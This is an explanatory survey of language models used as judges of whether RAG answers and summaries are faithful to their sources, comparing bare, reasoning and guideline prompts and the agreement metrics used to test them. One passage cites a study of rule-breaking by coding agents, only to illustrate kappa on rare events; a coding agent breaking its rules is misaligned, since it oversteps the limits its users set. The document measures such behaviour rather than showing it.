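# Language models as judges of faithfulness to a source: bare, reasoning and guideline prompts compared

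## The task, three kinds of prompt and measures of agreement

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer questions from documents instead of from what they learned in training. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to the question and the model uses them to write its answer. The passages should ground the answer in evidence that a reader can look up, but the model may add a detail that no passage contains or misstate what a passage says. Checking for these errors by hand is slow, so developers now often prompt a second language model to compare the answer with its source.

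Researchers call a model in that role a judge. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, represents judging as R = J(C1, …, Cn), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. In a faithfulness check, n is normally 1, so the judge sees one answer and its source, and returns a label or a score.

The errors are common enough to matter. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of the generated summaries that Google places above its search results, in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 single claims and had a judge compare each claim with the pages Google cited for it. About 11% of the claims failed. The cited pages contradicted or disagreed about 4.1% of the claims, and the text that the researchers could retrieve from those pages did not address another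 7.0%.

Legal RAG systems vary more widely. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight of them on questions about the EU's data-protection regulation and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The failure rate depends heavily on whether claims or answers are counted. A system that paired keyword search with GPT-5 failed on 1.5% of its claims about data protection, but 20.1% of its answers contained a failure, because an average answer made about 18 claims.

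### Faithful, true, complete

An answer is faithful, or grounded, when the source passage supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. The following example shows why faithfulness can be difficult to judge. It is modelled on one about the same mission in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025).

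> **Passage.** Apollo 11 launched on 16 July 1969 with Armstrong, Collins and Aldrin aboard. Four days later Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon.
>
> **Answer.** Apollo 11 lifted off from Florida on 16 July and landed on the Moon on 20 July. All three men walked on the Moon.

| Detail | True in the world? | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-off on 16 July | Yes | The passage states it |
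| Lift-off from Florida | Yes | The passage is silent |
| Landing on 20 July | Yes | It follows: 16 July plus four days |
| All three men walked on the Moon | No | The passage contradicts it |
| The crew's names | – | The answer omits them |

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines these relations exactly, using D for the document and E for knowledge of the outside world. A sentence has explicit support if D implies it and each event, relation or state in it has an equivalent in D. It has implicit support if D implies it without such a match, as with the landing date. It contradicts D if D implies its negation. It is fabricated if it neither contradicts D nor follows from D and E together. The paper calls the remaining sentences "Out-Dependent" because they follow from D and E together but not from D alone, as with Florida.

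The moonwalk example in the table depends on an inference. The passage says that three men flew and two landed, which does not logically rule out that Collins landed too. But Ding and colleagues treat ordinary knowledge of how people use language as part of the document, and a reader would infer from this wording that the third man did not land.

Researchers have not settled how to treat a detail like Florida. Under the definition above, it makes the answer unfaithful. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) follows the same approach, labelling a claim "ungrounded" if it may be true but lacks support in the retrieved text. The evaluation prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing company question-answering systems, instead instructs the judge to mark common knowledge as supported, so the judge could reasonably accept Florida as supported. In FaithBench,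 a collection of summaries with human labels, annotators could label such a detail "Benign". The benchmark's original scoring counted these cases as faithful, whereas Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) excluded them from their tests in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

There is a case for leniency, since few readers would object to Florida, but common knowledge has no clear limit. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary that turns "wearing a green jacket" into winning the Masters golf tournament, which a golfer would read as a paraphrase and anyone else as a new claim. Such cases, labelled Out-Dependent, made up about 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences in their set, compared with about 15% that were plainly unfaithful.

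An answer can also be faithful but false. If the passage had misprinted the year as 1968, an answer repeating 1968 would be both. The same can happen when a system uses an old news article to answer a question about the present. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) reported major accuracy issues, including outdated information, in 20% of the AI assistants' answers it reviewed. A judge given only the passage cannot catch such an error if the passage contains it.

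Completeness is separate from faithfulness. The Apollo answer never names the crew, which may make it less useful but adds nothing that the passage fails to support. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, states explicitly that neither an omission nor a refusal to answer is a failure of faithfulness. A system can therefore score well by writing very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) documents a case of this on a benchmark about Formula 1 racing, where the full list of relevant facts is known. The most faithful of the leading models covered only 46% of those facts, and the ranking of models changed once coverage counted as well.

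### Three ways of asking

A bare prompt asks for a verdict with no reasoning and no detailed criteria. For the Apollo answer it might read as follows, with the passage and the answer pasted underneath:

> Does the passage support every statement in the answer? Reply with one word: "faithful" or "unfaithful".

A chain-of-thought prompt asks the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict:

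> Does the passage support every statement in the answer? Go through the answer step by step and write out your reasoning. Then, on a last line, write one word: "faithful" or "unfaithful".

A guideline prompt contains criteria of the kind that human annotators work from:

> Does the passage support every statement in the answer? A statement has support if the passage states it, or if it follows from the passage, for instance by counting days. A statement that rests on outside knowledge has no support, even if it is true. A statement that conflicts with the passage has no support. Ignore anything the answer leaves out. Reply with one word: "faithful" or "unfaithful".

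These additions address different problems. Step-by-step reasoning should help a judge that would otherwise miss Florida, but it doesn't establish whether Florida counts as an error, so a model that treats the launch site as common knowledge can still reason its way to a pass. The guidelines settle that question but don't make the judge check for Florida in the first place. Whether either addition helps in practice has to be tested, and the results may differ between the two.

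The one-word verdict also doesn't show which unfaithful details the judge detected. A judge that detects only the moonwalk will correctly reply "unfaithful" to all three prompts, even though it missed Florida. If the last sentence of the answer were removed, the verdict would depend on Florida alone, and the test would be much harder.

The published names for these prompts are confusing. "Zero-shot" strictly means "without examples", whereas a few-shot prompt contains labelled examples. Li and colleagues accordingly list rules in the prompt and labelled examples as two separate techniques. None of the three Apollo prompts contains an example, so all three are zero-shot. Many papers nevertheless use the word only for the bare prompt. Peisakhovsky and colleagues treat "zero-shot", "few-shot" and "chain-of-thought" as rival methods. Ding and colleagues, however, use "zero-shot" for a prompt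 full of their definitions, which is a guideline prompt. Tamber and colleagues use it for a prompt that verifies a list of claims, a prompt from the FACTS Grounding benchmark and a chain-of-thought prompt. Two "zero-shot" scores from different papers may therefore come from very different prompts.

Prompts in actual use tend to mix the types. The *WinSyn* prompt has the judge break the answer into claims and gives rules for "supported", "partially supported" and "unsupported". It also requests a brief reason for each claim, but the output format puts the verdict first. Because a language model writes from left to right, the reason for a claim cannot influence the verdict on it, and in that respect the prompt is closer to a bare one. Xu and colleagues gave definitions of five labels and worked examples to a reasoning model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to work through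 a problem at length before it replies, even when the prompt does not ask it to.

### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers collect answers that people have already labelled and count how often the judge gives the same label. Suppose people labelled 20 answers unfaithful and 80 faithful. The judge flags 12 of the 20 unfaithful answers and misses 8. It also flags 4 of the 80 faithful ones and passes the other 76. The last column of the table gives the scores of a useless judge that passes everything.

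| Measure | Calculation | This judge | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (accuracy) | (12 + 76) / 100 | 88% | 80% |
| Recall: share of unfaithful answers that the judge flags | 12 / 20 | 60% | 0% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | 12 / 16 | 75% | undefined |
| False positive rate: share of faithful answers that the judge flags | 4 / 80 | 5% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of accuracy on unfaithful and on faithful answers | (60% + 95%) / 2 | 77.5% | 50% |
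| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 24 / (24 + 4 + 8) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) | 0.59 | 0 |

Because most answers are faithful, a judge that passes every answer scores only 8 points below the real one on raw agreement. Balanced accuracy and kappa show that it cannot tell faithful answers from unfaithful ones.

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if both raters flagged answers at random but at their own rates. In this example, people flag 20% of the answers and the judge flags 16%. By chance both would flag 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of answers and both would pass 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2%, so Pe is 0.704. The observed agreement is 0.88, which gives a kappa of 0.176 / 0.296, or about 0.59. Several papers also report macro F1, the average of the F1 for unfaithful answers and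 the F1 for faithful ones. It is about 0.80 for this judge and 0.44 for the one that passes everything.

Some of these numbers depend on how common unfaithful answers are. If the same judge, still with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, grades 2,000 answers of which only 100 are unfaithful, it makes 60 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. Raw agreement rises to 93%, while precision drops to 39% and kappa to about 0.44. Balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%.

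Published figures show the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59. The effect is more extreme in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which concerns rule-breaking by coding agents. Its Gemini-3-Flash judge reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but scored −0.01 and −0.02 on two types that hardly ever occurred. When violations are this rare, Pe is close to 1, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply.

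Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, conclude from problems like these that balanced accuracy should decide which judge to use. They start from the fact that people often use judges to compare systems. If a share x of a system's answers is unfaithful, a judge will report a share of recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x). The reported gap between two systems is then the true gap multiplied by (recall − false positive rate). For the judge in the table that factor is 0.55, so a true gap of 20 points, say between 10% and 30%, shows up as 11 points, between 10.5% and 21.5%. Balanced accuracy is this factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best available judge 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

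That is a good argument for using balanced accuracy to rank systems, but a weaker one where each flag leads to some action. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a model to find unsupported claims and then delete or rewrite them. Against human annotations the model had a recall of 86%, and their counts imply a false positive rate of about 27%, hence a balanced accuracy of about 79%. Yet only 40% of its flags were right, because supported claims greatly outnumbered unsupported ones. The claims came from 916 answers that a separate detector had picked out as suspect, and the system edited 83.5% of the 176 that annotators had found clean. Anyone running such a system would want to know its precision, or its recall at a fixed false positive rate, and balanced accuracy gives neither.

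How researchers draw the sample also matters. Xu and colleagues checked their judge on 100 claims, 20 for each of its five labels, and annotators agreed with 98 of the verdicts. They agreed with all 60 flags in the sample, which is strong evidence that the judge's precision is high. The check provides little evidence about recall, because the annotators looked at only 40 of the roughly 87,000 claims that the judge had passed.

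### How far to trust the human labels

All of these measures treat the human label as the right answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They ran four language models on 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, then inspected by hand the 344 items where a model disagreed with the label and gave plausible reasons. They judged 117 items (6.7% of the full set) mislabelled and another 159 (9.1%) ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because, as in the Florida example, the verdict depends on knowledge from outside the document. More often, the document was incomplete or indirect, or the wording allowed two readings.

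Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of judges. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth among the nine judges. The true number of bad labels is probably higher than Seo and colleagues found, since their method cannot detect a wrong label when all four models make the same mistake.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues went over 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources, and found errors in 128 of them. They too had a language model propose candidate errors for people to confirm. The labels are surely better for it, but they may lean towards the errors that language models are able to find, which would flatter the recall of the models under test. Even after this work the annotators did not always agree. On 150 examples labelled twice, raw agreement was 0.88 and kappa 0.73. (The judge in the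 table above has the same raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The difference lies entirely in how much agreement chance would produce.)

Assessors overlook things, but some of their errors also follow a pattern. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people apply the rule that one unsupported statement makes the whole text unfaithful. They had five open-weight models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then combined the results by taking either the minimum, which is the strict rule, or the mean, which gives credit for being mostly right. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the mean for all five models. With Qwen3-32B on HaluEval, for example, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. On the other two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for three of the five models.

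Noise in the models could produce such a result, because a single wrong flag changes the minimum far more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the models' error rates on 492 sentences and found them low enough for the conclusion to stand. They also had an annotator reread sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful". The annotator found that 24 of 27 such sentences were unfaithful on HaluEval, and 5 of 10 on the DiverSumm benchmark. The samples are small, but they are fairly clear evidence that the labels miss some unfaithful sentences.

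This finding complicates comparisons between prompts. A hurried annotator might well mark the Apollo answer as faithful with its last sentence removed, since everything left is true and nearly all of it is in the passage. A guideline prompt that makes the judge strict about Florida would then lower the judge's agreement with that annotator while bringing its verdicts closer to the definition. Lower agreement can therefore mean that the judge is worse or that it is stricter, and only rechecking the disputed cases can show which. Collot and colleagues object to kappa because it corrects for chance agreement between two raters, when in their view the truth is already known. With labels like these, it seems more accurate to treat the human as another fallible rater.

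### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A better score can be credited to a prompt only if nothing else changed with it. The most obvious thing to keep the same is the judge model. In the experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, three models judged the same 916 answers after the system had rewritten their unsupported claims. Qwen-2.5-32B found unsupported content in 65.2% of them and Gemma-2-27B in 97.7%. The judges agreed on which repair method left the fewest errors, so a comparison within one judge can be sound even when its absolute numbers are not. But comparing one prompt on Qwen with another on Gemma would not show which prompt was better, because the difference could come from the models.

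Scores can depend nearly as much on the test data. Tamber and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the same FACTS Grounding prompt on several datasets. Balanced accuracy was 82.6% on summaries from RAGTruth, a widely used set of annotated RAG answers, and 65.9% on FaithBench. FaithBench's creators chose articles because automatic detectors disagreed on them.

Output format can also affect precision and recall. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked models either for a yes-or-no verdict on a summary or for a list of its errors, and counted any summary with a non-empty list as unfaithful. The models reasoned step by step in both versions. Asking for a verdict gave higher precision but lower recall, and asking for a list gave a higher F1. If a study compares a bare prompt for a label with a chain-of-thought prompt for a list of errors, part of any gain in recall may therefore come from the list rather than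 the reasoning.

Labelled examples also complicate the comparison, because authors often add them along with guidelines. When Seo and colleagues put nine examples in the prompt, scores improved for 11 of 12 models. Even a bare prompt is ambiguous with a reasoning model, which may reason at length before giving its one-word reply. Zhang and colleagues ran their Qwen3 judges with this reasoning turned off. If a paper does not report whether reasoning was on, its bare and chain-of-thought prompts may differ less than their wording suggests.

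## Yes-or-no answers against step-by-step reasoning: the first tests in 2023

Researchers began comparing these prompts in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The models they tested are obsolete and none was a reasoning model, so the scores can't be used to predict how well today's judges perform. The disagreement between the experiments is still relevant, though. Reasoning before the verdict helped in some experiments and hurt in others that used nearly the same prompts and data.

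Most of the early tests used summaries. The judge received a news article and a summary that another program had written, and decided whether the summary was faithful to the article (the usual word in this literature is "consistent").

### ChatGPT with and without reasoning

*ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) compared two prompts on the same summaries, with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT, as the judge. Both prompts gave the same one-sentence definition of consistency, that the article must support all the information in the summary. The bare prompt then asked for yes or no, while the chain-of-thought prompt ended with "Explain your reasoning step by step then answer (yes or no) the question".

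The summaries came from SummaC, a benchmark that combines six human-labelled datasets. The last three columns give balanced accuracy in per cent and the change in points.

| Dataset | Summaries | Share faithful | Bare | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 63.3 | 74.3 | +11.0 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 76.5 | 83.3 | +6.8 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 74.7 | 79.5 | +4.8 |
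| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 56.9 | 61.4 | +4.5 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 80.9 | 82.6 | +1.7 |
| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 64.7 | 63.1 | −1.6 |

Reasoning helped on five of the six datasets. The two weakest results came from the only two datasets with summaries in the style of XSum, a news collection whose summaries paraphrase heavily. The summaries in the other four datasets are of CNN and Daily Mail articles and often copy whole sentences from them.

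Even with reasoning, the judge was far too lenient. Outside XSumFaith, it passed more than 95% of the faithful summaries but also many of the unfaithful ones. On Polytope, those figures imply that it caught fewer than 28% of the unfaithful summaries (2 × 61.4 − 95 = 27.8).

Luo and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT was relying on shared wording. For example, an article reported that welfare recipients made up half of a rental company's income. The summary copied the sentence without the words "half of", and ChatGPT judged it consistent. When they showed it the faulty sentence beside a correct one and asked which was more consistent, ChatGPT chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. It chose correctly in 85.2% of 373 such pairs, so it could often detect small differences when the prompt drew attention to them.

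ChatGPT also confused faithfulness with completeness. In a separate task that used a scale from 1 to 10, it gave a 1 to a summary that three experts had all rated fully consistent. The reason it gave was that the summary left out other facts from the article.

Two details make the gain from reasoning hard to interpret. Despite the instructions, the judge often gave its verdict before its reasons, so the chain-of-thought scores include replies whose reasoning could not have affected the verdict. The researchers also counted replies such as "partially consistent" as verdicts of unfaithfulness. A judge that writes several sentences can hedge like this more easily than one that writes a single word, so part of the gain may come from this rule.

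### Two reruns with the opposite result

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger benchmark called AggreFact, and a later revision of the paper tested ChatGPT as a judge, using both of Luo's prompts word for word. AggreFact draws on nine datasets, including five of the six in the table above, and groups the summaries by source and by the age of the program that wrote them. The bare prompt scored 4 to 17 points higher than the step-by-step prompt in all six groups.

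The two teams' results conflict most sharply on FactCC, where both tested 503 summaries. Asking for reasoning raised balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 79.5% in Luo and colleagues' test but lowered it from 79.3% to 69.7% in Tang and colleagues' test. The model may have changed between the two runs, or the teams may have converted its free-text replies into verdicts differently. Whatever the cause, the prompt's effect was small or unstable enough for such differences to reverse it.

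A follow-up by the original team also found worse results with reasoning. Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2024), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation of Summarisation in the Era of Large Language Models*, told the judge to end its reasoning with a fixed phrase containing the verdict, which should have prevented it from answering first. On AggreFact, ChatGPT scored 69.0% with the bare prompt and 66.6% with reasoning. With labelled examples in both prompts, the scores were 71.8% and 67.0%. The nine open-weight models all scored between 47% and 56% with either zero-shot prompt, which is too close to guessing to show whether reasoning helps.

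### Seventeen models and five groups of prompts

Only a test of several models can show whether reasoning helps some and not others. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 language models on 150 items selected from FactCC. In 125 of the items, a program had introduced an error by swapping a date, name, number or pronoun or by negating a sentence. The other 25 were faithful.

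The researchers tried five groups of prompts:

- **Zero-shot:** a short task description, in three versions with different amounts of detail.
- **Few-shot:** the description plus one to three labelled examples.
- **Chain-of-thought:** reasoning, then the answer, with and without examples.
- **Generate-with-evidence:** the answer, then evidence for it, with and without examples.
- **Persona:** the model plays a journalist checking facts before publication.

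The table shows the average balanced accuracy, in per cent, of the six strongest models with three of these groups.

| Judge | Zero-shot | Reasoning first | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84.3 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.3 | 85.5 | 76.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.3 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| Bard | 79.3 | 82.0 | 71.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 77.2 |

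Five small open-weight models could not handle the longer prompts. Of the other twelve, eight scored higher with reasoning than with the zero-shot prompts, mostly by 3 to 6 points. With reasoning, GPT-4, the best judge, lost 5.6 points and PaLM 2 lost 9.2. The weakest models stayed near 50% with every prompt. The data are too limited to conclude that reasoning helps models of middling ability and hinders strong ones. Only 25 items were faithful, so one changed verdict on a faithful item moves a prompt's score by 2 points. The chain-of-thought group also included prompts with examples, and examples alone raised Claude's score by 7.5 points.

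Laban and colleagues write that 8 of 12 models did better when they gave evidence after the answer than when they reasoned first, but their table shows 10 of 12 doing better when they reasoned first. If the table's two columns were swapped by mistake, only five models would have gained from reasoning. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 scored below their zero-shot results in both columns, so their scores fell whichever version is right.

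The researchers then checked whether correct verdicts came with correct explanations. Annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from 16 of the models, all for summaries that had a known error and that the model had judged inconsistent. For example, one summary referred to the television presenter Mary Berry as "he". GPT-4 pointed out the pronoun error. Alpaca-13B also called the summary inconsistent, but wrongly claimed that the article never mentioned Berry leaving the show.

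Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard gave fully correct explanations more than half the time, and nine models did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo's verdicts were more accurate than Claude's, but it gave only about half as many correct explanations. With yes-or-no scoring, a model therefore gets credit even when it flags the right summary for the wrong reason.

### SummEdits

Laban and colleagues also built a new benchmark, SummEdits, because they found the existing labels unreliable. An annotator first checked that a summary was faithful and well written. ChatGPT then produced about 30 versions with small edits, some harmless and some not. One edit, for instance, changed "limited" data to "abundant" data in a summary about training. The same annotator labeled every version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers discarded the borderline ones.

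Since the annotator already knows the document and only has to judge the edit, the work is quick and annotators rarely disagree. Kappa between annotators was 0.82 with the borderline cases included and 0.92 after they were removed. The benchmark has 6,348 summaries from ten domains, including news, US bills, Shakespeare scenes and sales calls. It cost about $300 per domain, compared with an estimated $6,000 for the older annotation method.

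In the SummEdits tests, each model received one zero-shot prompt. GPT-4 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, GPT-3.5-turbo 71.3% and Claude 1.3 59.8%, while estimated human performance was 90.9%. GPT-4 did worst on the bills, at 71.1%. Its overall score rose to 88.9% when the prompt also included the original, correct summary. GPT-4 could therefore usually recognise a harmful edit when it had the original wording for comparison, and most of its difficulty lay in finding the relevant facts in the document. The results do not include a chain-of-thought prompt, which might have helped with that search.

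### ChainPoll: reasoning several times and counting the votes

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on the same answer. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, turned this variation into a score. Both worked at Galileo, a company that sells the method as part of its evaluation platform. It has three steps:

1. Ask GPT-3.5-turbo whether the answer contains a hallucination, with a prompt that calls for a systematic explanation before the verdict.
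2. Run the same prompt several times, usually five.
3. Divide the number of "yes" verdicts by the number of runs.

If three runs out of five find a hallucination, the score is 0.6. The user then sets the threshold above which an answer is flagged, raising it to reduce false alarms or lowering it to catch more errors.

Friel and Sanyal measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a single yes-or-no verdict, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

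Voting can raise this figure without any improvement in the reasoning. For example, a judge that flags unfaithful answers in 60% of runs and faithful ones in 20% would have an AUROC of 0.70 with one run and about 0.91 with five, if the errors in different runs are independent. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same answer, so the gain is smaller, and there is no gain if the judge gives the same verdict in every run.

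Friel and Sanyal's only ablation (a test that removes one component) replaced their detailed chain-of-thought prompt with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and kept the voting. AUROC fell from 0.785 to 0.707 on questions about Covid-19 answered from retrieved passages, and from 0.794 to 0.537 on DROP, whose questions require steps such as subtracting one number in a passage from another. The wording of the reasoning prompt clearly mattered, especially for arithmetic. But both versions used reasoning and voting, so the test does not measure the contribution of either. Separating the two would require testing a bare prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, each with one run and with five.

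G-Eval, an earlier method, averages ratings from 1 to 5 over 20 runs. According to Friel and Sanyal, it either asks for no reasoning or asks for it after the rating. With the same judge model, it scored 0.650 on the Covid-19 questions and 0.517 on DROP, so repeated sampling alone does not guarantee a good result. G-Eval also differs from Friel and Sanyal's method in its prompts and rating scale, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

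These scores don't measure agreement with people either. GPT-4 supplied all the labels for the Covid-19 answers. Friel and Sanyal justified using it because it had agreed closely with human annotators on another dataset, but that dataset tested whether statements were true in the world, not whether a passage supported them. For DROP, they labelled an answer as hallucinated if it shared no words with the reference answer, which is closer to a test of correctness than of faithfulness.

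### Weak judges, old summarizers and noisy labels

The models given chain-of-thought prompts reasoned badly and did not reliably reason before answering. Poor results for reasoning in 2023 may therefore be due more to the models than to the method. Later researchers reused Luo's prompt with stronger models as judges.

The summaries were already dated in 2023, and many came from programs that made obvious mistakes. Friel and Sanyal quote one from SummEval containing the line "the foxes host the foxes at west brom in sunday". GPT-4 found hallucinations in 20% of the SummEval summaries, but in only 3% of those that ChatGPT wrote for the same articles. On the CNN and Daily Mail part of AggreFact, Tang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on average for the newest summarizers than for the oldest. A prompt that catches garbled sentences may do little to detect one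 unsupported detail in a fluent answer.

The 2024 follow-up by Luo and colleagues included a harder test. ChatGPT and another language model, Vicuna, had written 170 summaries of clinical research, and medical experts found 95 of them unfaithful. Every automatic method performed poorly on this set, and the proprietary models tended to accept summaries that the experts had judged unfaithful.

The labels on the older summaries were also doubtful. While merging their nine datasets, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and settled these cases themselves. Laban and colleagues later examined 101 AggreFact summaries that were labelled "consistent" but that GPT-4 had flagged. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation identified a real error that the annotators had missed. Some of the loss from reasoning in the AggreFact reruns may likewise reflect stricter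 rather than worse judging.

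## A judge that returns only a label: the TREC 2024 comparison with people

The 2023 tests mostly used summaries. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison on RAG answers from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, labelled the same sentences from 45 systems' answers to 36 questions.

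The questions, such as "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships", came from Bing's search logs and called for long answers. The systems split their answers into sentences and attached citations to web passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but to save money the assessors and GPT-4o read only the first. The labels therefore record whether one passage supports one sentence, which is narrower than faithfulness. A sentence that draws on two passages may get a poor label even if the passages together support all of it.

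### The prompt and the two human conditions

GPT-4o received one sentence and one passage at a time. The prompt included a warning that fluent answers can contain slight inaccuracies, and it suggested checking whether it would be accurate to say "according to the citation" followed by the sentence. It also gave one-line definitions of three labels. "Full support" means that the passage supports all the information in the sentence, "partial support" that it supports some parts but others are missing, and "no support" that it supports none. The model had to reply with only the label.

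This is close to a bare prompt. It asks for no reasoning, and its short definitions don't cover most of what detailed guidelines would, such as whether common knowledge needs a source. Thakur and colleagues did not test a chain-of-thought or guideline version, so their study can show how well a label-only judge matches people, but not whether a different prompt would have matched them better.

For 22 questions, with 6,742 sentence–passage pairs, the assessors labelled from scratch. For the other 14 questions, with 4,165 pairs, they saw GPT-4o's label beside each sentence and could keep or change it, which the researchers call post-editing. The assessors and GPT-4o gave exactly the same label to 56% of the pairs labelled from scratch and 72% of the post-edited pairs.

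The table breaks down the from-scratch condition as percentages of all pairs. Some cells come from the paper's text, and the others are calculated from its label totals.

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| None | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

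GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessor, giving a higher label to 31% of pairs and a lower one to 13%. In the most common disagreement, which accounted for 15.1% of pairs, the assessor labeled the sentence unsupported and GPT-4o labeled it partly supported.

Thakur and colleagues don't report Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) for the full set, but the totals are enough to calculate it. Chance agreement is 0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 33.9%, so kappa is (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33. The same calculation gives about 0.57 for the post-editing condition.

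A kappa of 0.33 is low, though it counts a disagreement between "full" and "partial" as heavily as one between "full" and "none". Linear weighting, which gives half credit for neighbouring labels, raises it to about 0.43.

Counting only "full support" as faithful turns the table's labels into yes-or-no judgments, which are closer to what other studies asked for. On that basis, GPT-4o flagged as unfaithful 73% of the sentences that assessors found unfaithful and 26% of those they found faithful. Its balanced accuracy was about 74%, treating the assessors' labels as correct.

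### What happens when people see the model's label

Agreement may have risen from 56% to 72% because the model's labels helped assessors judge more accurately. An assessor who sees "full support" may look again and find a line they would otherwise have missed. The rise could also come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is shown, in which case agreement partly measures the model's influence on the assessor. For example, someone who reads "partial support" before reading the passage may find one supported phrase and stop there.

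The disagreements that disappeared fit the second explanation fairly well. Pairs on which person and model were one step apart fell from about 37% to 20% of the total, while pairs that one labelled "full" and the other "none" stayed between 7% and 8%. The assessors seem to have accepted the model's label in borderline cases but still overruled it when they saw a clear mistake. If the suggestions had mainly helped them find overlooked evidence, the large disagreements should have become less common too, since an assessor who misses the key line will often write "none" where the right label is "full".

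The two conditions used different questions, which could account for some of the difference between their results. GPT-4o assigned its three labels in similar proportions in both, so the second set was probably not much easier, but nobody labelled the same pairs under both conditions.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran that kind of controlled test on a different task. They recruited 410 online workers to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, many of them about Covid-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, with 200 excerpts, people who worked unaided chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. Among people who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them.

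Showing workers a model's suggestions did not save them time, but it made the model appear better. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Themes are a matter of interpretation, and the unaided workers often disagreed with one another. The effect was probably smaller at TREC, because NIST's assessors were trained and a question such as whether a passage gives someone's age leaves less room for suggestion. Even so, the 72% shouldn't be read as a measure of GPT-4o's accuracy. Edited labels are also a poor basis for comparing prompts, because they lean towards the output of the original model and prompt, so a better prompt would lose points for departing from them.

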